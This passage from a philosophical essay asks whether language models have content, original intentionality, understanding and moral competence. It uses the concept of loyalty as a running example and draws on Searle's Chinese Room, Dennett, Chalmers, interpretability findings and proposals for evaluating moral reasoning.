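Contradiction by a user comes closer, because the model's earlier claims are still in the conversation. Whether it counts depends on why the model changes its answer. If insistence changes the answer as effectively as evidence does, the user has only steered the model, much as researchers do when they shift an activation along a direction.

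### Was the clerk disloyal?

Suppose the clerk who reported a friend's fraud tells a language model about it and says, "I was disloyal." The model replies that the friend was ruining other people, and that loyalty doesn't require silence about that.

If the clerk only repeats the accusation, this gives the model no new reason to withdraw its claim. Suppose the clerk adds that the friend had already agreed to confess the next morning, and that the clerk reported him that night to collect a reward. These facts remove much of the support for the model's claim, so it should retract the claim or find better grounds. It should also apply the same judgment to a colleague who did the same thing, or identify a relevant difference. A model that did all this would be accountable for its use of "disloyal", at least during the conversation.

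The model could also correct the clerk. If the clerk had earlier praised a nurse for reporting a friend who stole medicine, the model could ask why the nurse was loyal and the clerk wasn't. To do so, it would have to track the clerk's commitments, which resembles Brandom's scorekeeping.

Counting how people use the word wouldn't settle the dispute. If most people call such reports disloyal, the clerk's view is the usual one, but the model can still give reasons against it. Reaching a fixed point wouldn't settle it either, since the clerk might type "fine" only to end the conversation. Their disagreement may also be smaller than it seems, because "disloyal" both describes and condemns. The clerk could mean that the report broke a friend's trust, while the model's denial could mean only that the report wasn't wrong. Both positions allow that the report was disloyal and still the right thing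 to do.

It is difficult to hold a model to its claims after a conversation ends. The clerk's friends can remember next week what the clerk said about loyalty, and trust the clerk less if it turns out to have been empty talk. But another copy of the model may be telling the friend that the report was a betrayal. If the copies are one speaker, that speaker has contradicted itself without detecting it. If each conversation has its own speaker, each may be consistent, but nobody can hold it to its claims afterward. A lasting memory would help, provided that the model treated its old claims as its own and had to defend or withdraw them. The company that runs the model can answer for the harm its product does, but the company never made a claim about the clerk.

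## Content, intentionality and understanding

A model that could defend its use of "disloyal" against the clerk would do much of what we expect from someone who understands the word. But that leaves open which of four claims are true of it:

1. *Content:* some of its internal states are about loyalty, and can be wrong about it.
2. *Original intentionality:* these states are about loyalty whether or not anyone interprets them.
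3. *Understanding:* the model grasps what loyalty is and can use this in thinking and acting.
4. *Consciousness:* the model has experiences.

Philosophers disagree about whether each claim supports the next. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer original intentionality from content when a state has the right history of selection. Cojocariu does not make this inference, because human raters decided what counted as success in that history. Daniel Dennett thinks no intentionality is original.

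Coelho Mollo and Millière don't go on to address understanding, but Lyre (2024) holds in *Understanding AI* that language models with grounded states already understand the language they generate, "at least in an elementary sense".

John Searle tied understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that people who reject this link can hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* reports that Anders Søgaard rejects the link because people can understand language unconsciously. Consciousness also doesn't guarantee an understanding of human language, since a robot might be conscious in the way a dog is and understand none.

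### The Chinese Room, step by step

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him Chinese characters, and he follows the rules to write answers that a native speaker would accept. He doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

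SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, gives his later, formal version of the argument:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The first premise applies to vectors too, because Searle could do a language model's arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. Few people deny the second premise, so the argument depends mainly on the third. Searle treats it as a logical truth, because the same syntax allows endlessly many interpretations. Putnam uses his permutation to make a similar point about the sentences of a language.

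But even if all three premises are true, they show only that a program isn't enough by itself. A machine running the program might have content because of something else, such as its connections to the world or its training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept Searle's third premise, since their Swamp LLM has all the right weights but no content.

Searle cannot rule out meaning in machines without his further claim that features of the brain cause intentionality. He infers that anything else that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. This is plausible if it means only the powers that matter for intentionality, but it leaves open which powers those are and whether a computer could have them.

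*Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that neural networks have refuted Searle empirically. In 1984 he doubted that brains compute anything when they recognise a face, and he treated such abilities as specifically biological. Neural networks running as programs on ordinary computers now recognise faces, so Searle was wrong about what recognition requires. But their success doesn't refute the Chinese Room, which already assumes that the program performs perfectly.

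The same paper argues that even mechanical rule-following involves some "minimal semantic contents", because the machine has to identify each symbol as a symbol. This seems too generous, since a lock responds to the shape of a key without the shape meaning anything to it.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

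This answer assumes that Searle would understand whatever a system inside him understood. Suppose someone asks him in English what his last Chinese answer said about loyalty. He has no idea, but if they ask in Chinese, they get a good explanation. Searle takes the English reply as decisive. A defender of the system can say that this reply comes from Searle rather than from the system.

Our intuitions about the case may also be unreliable because of its scale. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need more than 2,000 years to produce a single token.

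The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot that can see and move. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responds by putting the room inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from a television camera and others control the robot's arms and legs. Inside the room, he still understands only the rules. He adds that the reply "tacitly concedes" that there is more to cognition than manipulating symbols.

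Searle is right about the concession, but it is a problem only for someone who thought the program was sufficient. The rest of his response has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. Searle doesn't know that certain symbols come from a camera, but that doesn't show that the whole robot is out of contact with the world.

### Is any intentionality original?

Searle holds that the words in a book have only derived intentionality, while readers' thoughts have original intentionality. He also recognises a metaphorical kind, as when someone says a lawn is thirsty.

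Dennett's best-known argument against this distinction, from 1987, starts with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts the machine into a state we can call Q. If a metal slug triggers Q, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose its owners then ship it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which trigger Q equally well. Q now means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter triggers it by mistake, even though the machine's insides haven't changed.

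Searle could agree, because the content of Q comes from the owners. Dennett then imagines a robot designed to protect someone's frozen body for several centuries. It has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its designer never foresaw. Its goals still come from the designer, so on Searle's view its intentionality would be derived, however sophisticated it became. Dennett argues that our own intentionality is derived in the same way, since evolution shaped us as machines for preserving genes.

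One objection is that all borrowed meaning must have a source. If a map means something only because a reader interprets it, the reader's own thoughts must already mean something, and we can't keep explaining the meaning of each interpreter's thoughts by appealing to another interpreter. Dennett can reply that natural selection is not an interpreter, so the chain of explanation ends in a process that has no thoughts.

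This is a good reply, but it changes what "derived" means. If natural selection isn't an interpreter, the intentionality it produces would usually count as original.

Dennett and Searle also disagree about how definite content is. Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about what a state means than the interpretation that best explains and predicts behaviour. If "fairness" and "what raters approve of" explain a model's behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which of them its state represents. The same could be true of a child who learned "fair" from parents' approval. Searle would find this absurd, because people seem to know directly what they mean.

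### If only conscious states have original content

Some philosophers think consciousness makes intentionality original. Searle, for example, held that an unconscious mental state is about something only if it could in principle become conscious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein mention a related theory by George Graham and colleagues that bases representation on conscious experience. They set it aside because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the experiences the theory requires.

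The view is attractive partly because conscious thoughts seem to have definite contents. Someone who thinks "Ruth is loyal" seems to be thinking about loyalty, not about something that could be either loyalty or a good imitation of it, even though a good imitation might have prompted the same thought. Theories that explain content by causes or selection have trouble explaining why the thought would be about loyalty alone.

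If original content depends on consciousness, the other accounts of grounding don't explain it. Conceptual spaces, chains of speakers, selection and correction could explain how a state comes to carry information, or why it is useful to interpret the state as being about loyalty, but they couldn't give an unconscious system meanings of its own. The frog's detector would represent food in its own right only if frogs were conscious. We also couldn't tell whether a model's vector for "loyal" had original content without finding out whether the model was conscious, which probes and steering don't measure.

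Priming experiments, which Lyre cites, are awkward for this view because they suggest that people can process the meanings of words unconsciously. A defender can answer that these unconscious states get their content from their links to conscious ones, but must then explain how those links provide it.

Twin Earth is a harder problem. If people on both planets have the same experiences when they think about "water", consciousness can't by itself determine which liquid they refer to. At most, it could determine content that people on both planets share. Conscious thoughts also aren't always as definite as they seem. Someone can consciously think about loyalty without having a settled view on whether an accomplice who hides a stolen car is being loyal.

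### Can something think without senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a different requirement. He challenges the second premise of this argument:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers asks whether there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never had any senses or mental imagery. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still affirm that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no senses at all. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

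Chalmers argues that if such a system is conceivable, it is possible, unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. One possible reason is that every concept consists partly of sensory representations, but he thinks the evidence supports this only for some concepts, such as "red". Another is that all thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, which Putnam's example makes plausible for "water" but not for "two". Finally, thinking might turn out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing. The AI system would then only be doing something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a system that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks.

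This is a strong argument against the claim that all thought requires senses, but "loyal" is harder to account for than "two". A pure thinker could reason about a relation that holds between some individuals and not others, but it is difficult to see what would make that relation loyalty rather than another with the same logical structure. Chalmers accepts significant limits on what pure thinkers could think.

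Language models are not pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs and their training text comes from people who have had and lost friends. Chalmers argues only that this objection fails to show that language models can't think, and he doesn't claim that they do.

### Three kinds of understanding inside a network

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask what kinds of understanding a model's internal workings could support. They take understanding something to be grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

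*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It reached its strongest activity only for that bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

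A feature for loyalty would have to pass the same three tests. The loyalty directions that Yu and colleagues found might fail the second, because they are so similar to the directions for authority.

With *state-of-the-world understanding*, a model connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also track changes, as Othello-GPT does when a move flips discs. A model reading a novel would need this kind of understanding to link Ruth to the secret she has kept for Tom, and to update that link when she sells the secret in the last chapter.

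*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them. A clear example comes from a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and subtract 113 whenever the total reached 113 or more, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

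It had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it in effect scores each possible answer *c* by combining values of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different whole numbers k. The cosine is 1 when *c* is correct. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. With k = 30, it would score only −0.10. Combining several values of k therefore makes the correct answer stand out.

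Loyalty may not have a rule like this. If McDowell is right that loyal acts have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise, no compact formula would correctly pick out every loyal act. A model that lacks such a formula might then understand "loyal" in much the way people do.

Beckmann and Queloz also find a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, some of them very shallow. One model had a circuit that correctly followed the logic of syllogisms, but other mechanisms could outweigh it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises about apples than one with sensible premises. Similarly, a model might contain a good representation of what loyalty requires, yet call an act disloyal because the words "friend" and "secret" appear together, a shortcut that would often give the right verdict without drawing on what the model understands.

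### Grounding by degrees

Lyre thinks grounding has three dimensions, each of which comes in degrees, and that we should stop looking for a yes or no answer. *Functional grounding* comes from the roles that words or states play in relation to each other, as when a chess program learns what a bishop does by playing against itself. *Social grounding* comes from taking part in a community's use of language, and *causal grounding* comes from contact with the world. He credits models with reasonable functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding through the people who wrote their training text.

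He illustrates causal grounding with Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, radio and a telephone. We could then give him pictures, direct perception and finally the ability to move and act. Each addition gives him more direct contact with the world, and there is no obvious point at which his words start to mean something.

Lyre also puts the burden of proof on sceptics who think models are "semantic zombies", his term for systems that only behave *as if* their states had content. We attribute content to states in order to explain behaviour, so someone who denies the content has to explain the behaviour in another way. A table listing a reply to every possible conversation would explain it, but no such table could exist in practice, and language models don't work by looking up replies.

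This is a good argument against the idea that models merely look up answers. It is less effective against Searle, who can say that the program explains the behaviour. Lyre's conclusion also depends on counting a modest amount of grounding as elementary understanding. Someone who thinks understanding requires more can accept his three dimensions without accepting his conclusion.

### Do language models believe anything?

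Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. For the first question, they take five conditions from theories of representation. A model's internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. They conclude that models meet all five.

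Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about the second question. On *interpretationist* theories, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of what it does. *Representationalist* theories also require internal states that play the right roles in producing action. On either kind of theory, a model's outputs have to be stable enough to look like the pursuit of goals. A model that recommends loyalty in one conversation and betrayal in the next, depending on how the user words the question, may not desire either. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of this stability when models play games, but they consider it inconclusive.

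Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend AI cognition more directly. Their 2025 argument, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, is that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This avoids having to choose a theory of belief first. But a sceptic will say that models "answer" only in the loose sense that a calculator does, and that the room in Searle's example also produces answers. Cappelen and Dever would then have to show why models answer in the ordinary sense, which seems hard to do without some view of what belief requires.

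Other philosophers think that causal facts, however many we add, never amount to meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related point against language models, arguing that few effects represent their causes. Paul Boghossian has treated representation as primitive, meaning that we can't explain it in more basic terms. On such a view, a model could satisfy all five of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions and still represent nothing. But we also have only causal facts to go on when we study other people's brains. If representation is something further, the sceptic needs to explain why we should expect it in other people but not in machines.

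### What moral understanding involves

A person who understands loyalty can usually recognise a disloyal act, see why it is disloyal, apply that reason to new cases, and be moved by it. Whether understanding requires the last of these is controversial, since a judge who sells verdicts seems to understand justice without caring about it.

Most moral tests of language models examine only whether their verdicts match those of humans. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object to this focus and would rather assess the quality of the models' reasoning. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues similarly distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

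The difference matters because of what the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) says a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning while "lacking stable underlying commitments". It may have been trained on the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, the roadmap therefore recommends unfamiliar cases designed to expose imitation.

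In *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb give a matched pair of cases for a university class. A man doesn't know that he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A model that reacts only to the superficial resemblance to incest would treat both cases the same way, but one that understands betrayal should at least detect that only the first involves deceiving the husband.

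The roadmap also recommends changing one detail at a time, including details that shouldn't matter. Suppose Ruth has promised to keep Tom's illness secret, and she tells his employer in exchange for a promotion. A test could make the following changes:

| Change to the story | Is it still disloyal? |
|---|---|
| She tells the employer on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Yes |
| The question is multiple-choice instead of open-ended | Yes |
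| Tom had released her from the promise and asked her to tell | No |
| Tom has collapsed, and she tells only his doctor | Probably not |

A model that understands why the original act was disloyal should change its verdict for the last two rows but not for the first two. The second row is worth checking because, in research the roadmap cites, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple-choice.

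Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally outperformed non-experts on standard moral vignettes. But when the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. This suggests that standard vignettes make the task easier by leaving out details that a model would otherwise have to recognize as irrelevant.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that irrelevant noise changed how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but not what those features meant. This is evidence that the models are stable, but not necessarily that they are accurate, because a model that always omitted Ruth's promise would also be stable.

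Behaviour can therefore provide good evidence about the first three abilities, especially when the cases are new. It can't fully establish that a model understands why an act is disloyal, because the model's mix of mechanisms might produce the right answers for shallow reasons. Researchers could check further by removing the model's internal representation of Ruth's promise. If the verdict stays the same, the promise was probably not the model's reason, whatever explanation it gave.

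We can test only part of what it means to be moved by loyalty. An experimenter could give an AI agent a task in which keeping a promise to a partner lowers its score. If the agent keeps the promise, its judgment about loyalty may have affected its choice, or training may have taught it to keep promises regardless of that judgment. Varying the partner's conduct would help separate these explanations. These tests would not show that the agent felt anything for its partner.

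There may also be no single correct set of answers. The roadmap acknowledges that morality varies across cultures and suggests that culturally specific tests may be needed. The case of the police officer who refuses to testify against a colleague shows that "loyal" would need them. A model could be competent by one community's standards and still misjudge what another expects of a friend.

Joshua May, one of the roadmap's co-authors, doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but he allows that future ones might. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems probably reason about morality better than the median person. Both could be right, because a model can produce better moral arguments than most people without being guided by the considerations it mentions.

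### Moral agency and moral status

If a model's "loyal" vector is about loyalty, this removes one obstacle to moral agency, because an agent can't refuse to do something *because* it would be disloyal unless it can represent it as disloyal. But representing loyalty doesn't supply motivation, responsibility or concern for others, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes are also required for moral competence in the strong sense. The paper concludes that current models lack that competence.

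Moral *status* is a separate matter. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a view on which harming someone involves frustrating their desires, but add that consciousness may also be necessary. A vector that accurately represents betrayal is neither a desire nor an experience. The frog's detector has content on most teleosemantic theories, but if frogs matter morally, it is probably because they can suffer.

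Moral status doesn't require grounded moral concepts either. A newborn has no concept of loyalty, but we can still wrong it by abandoning it. If a language model could suffer, how we treated it would matter even if its word "loyal" had only the meaning its readers gave it.
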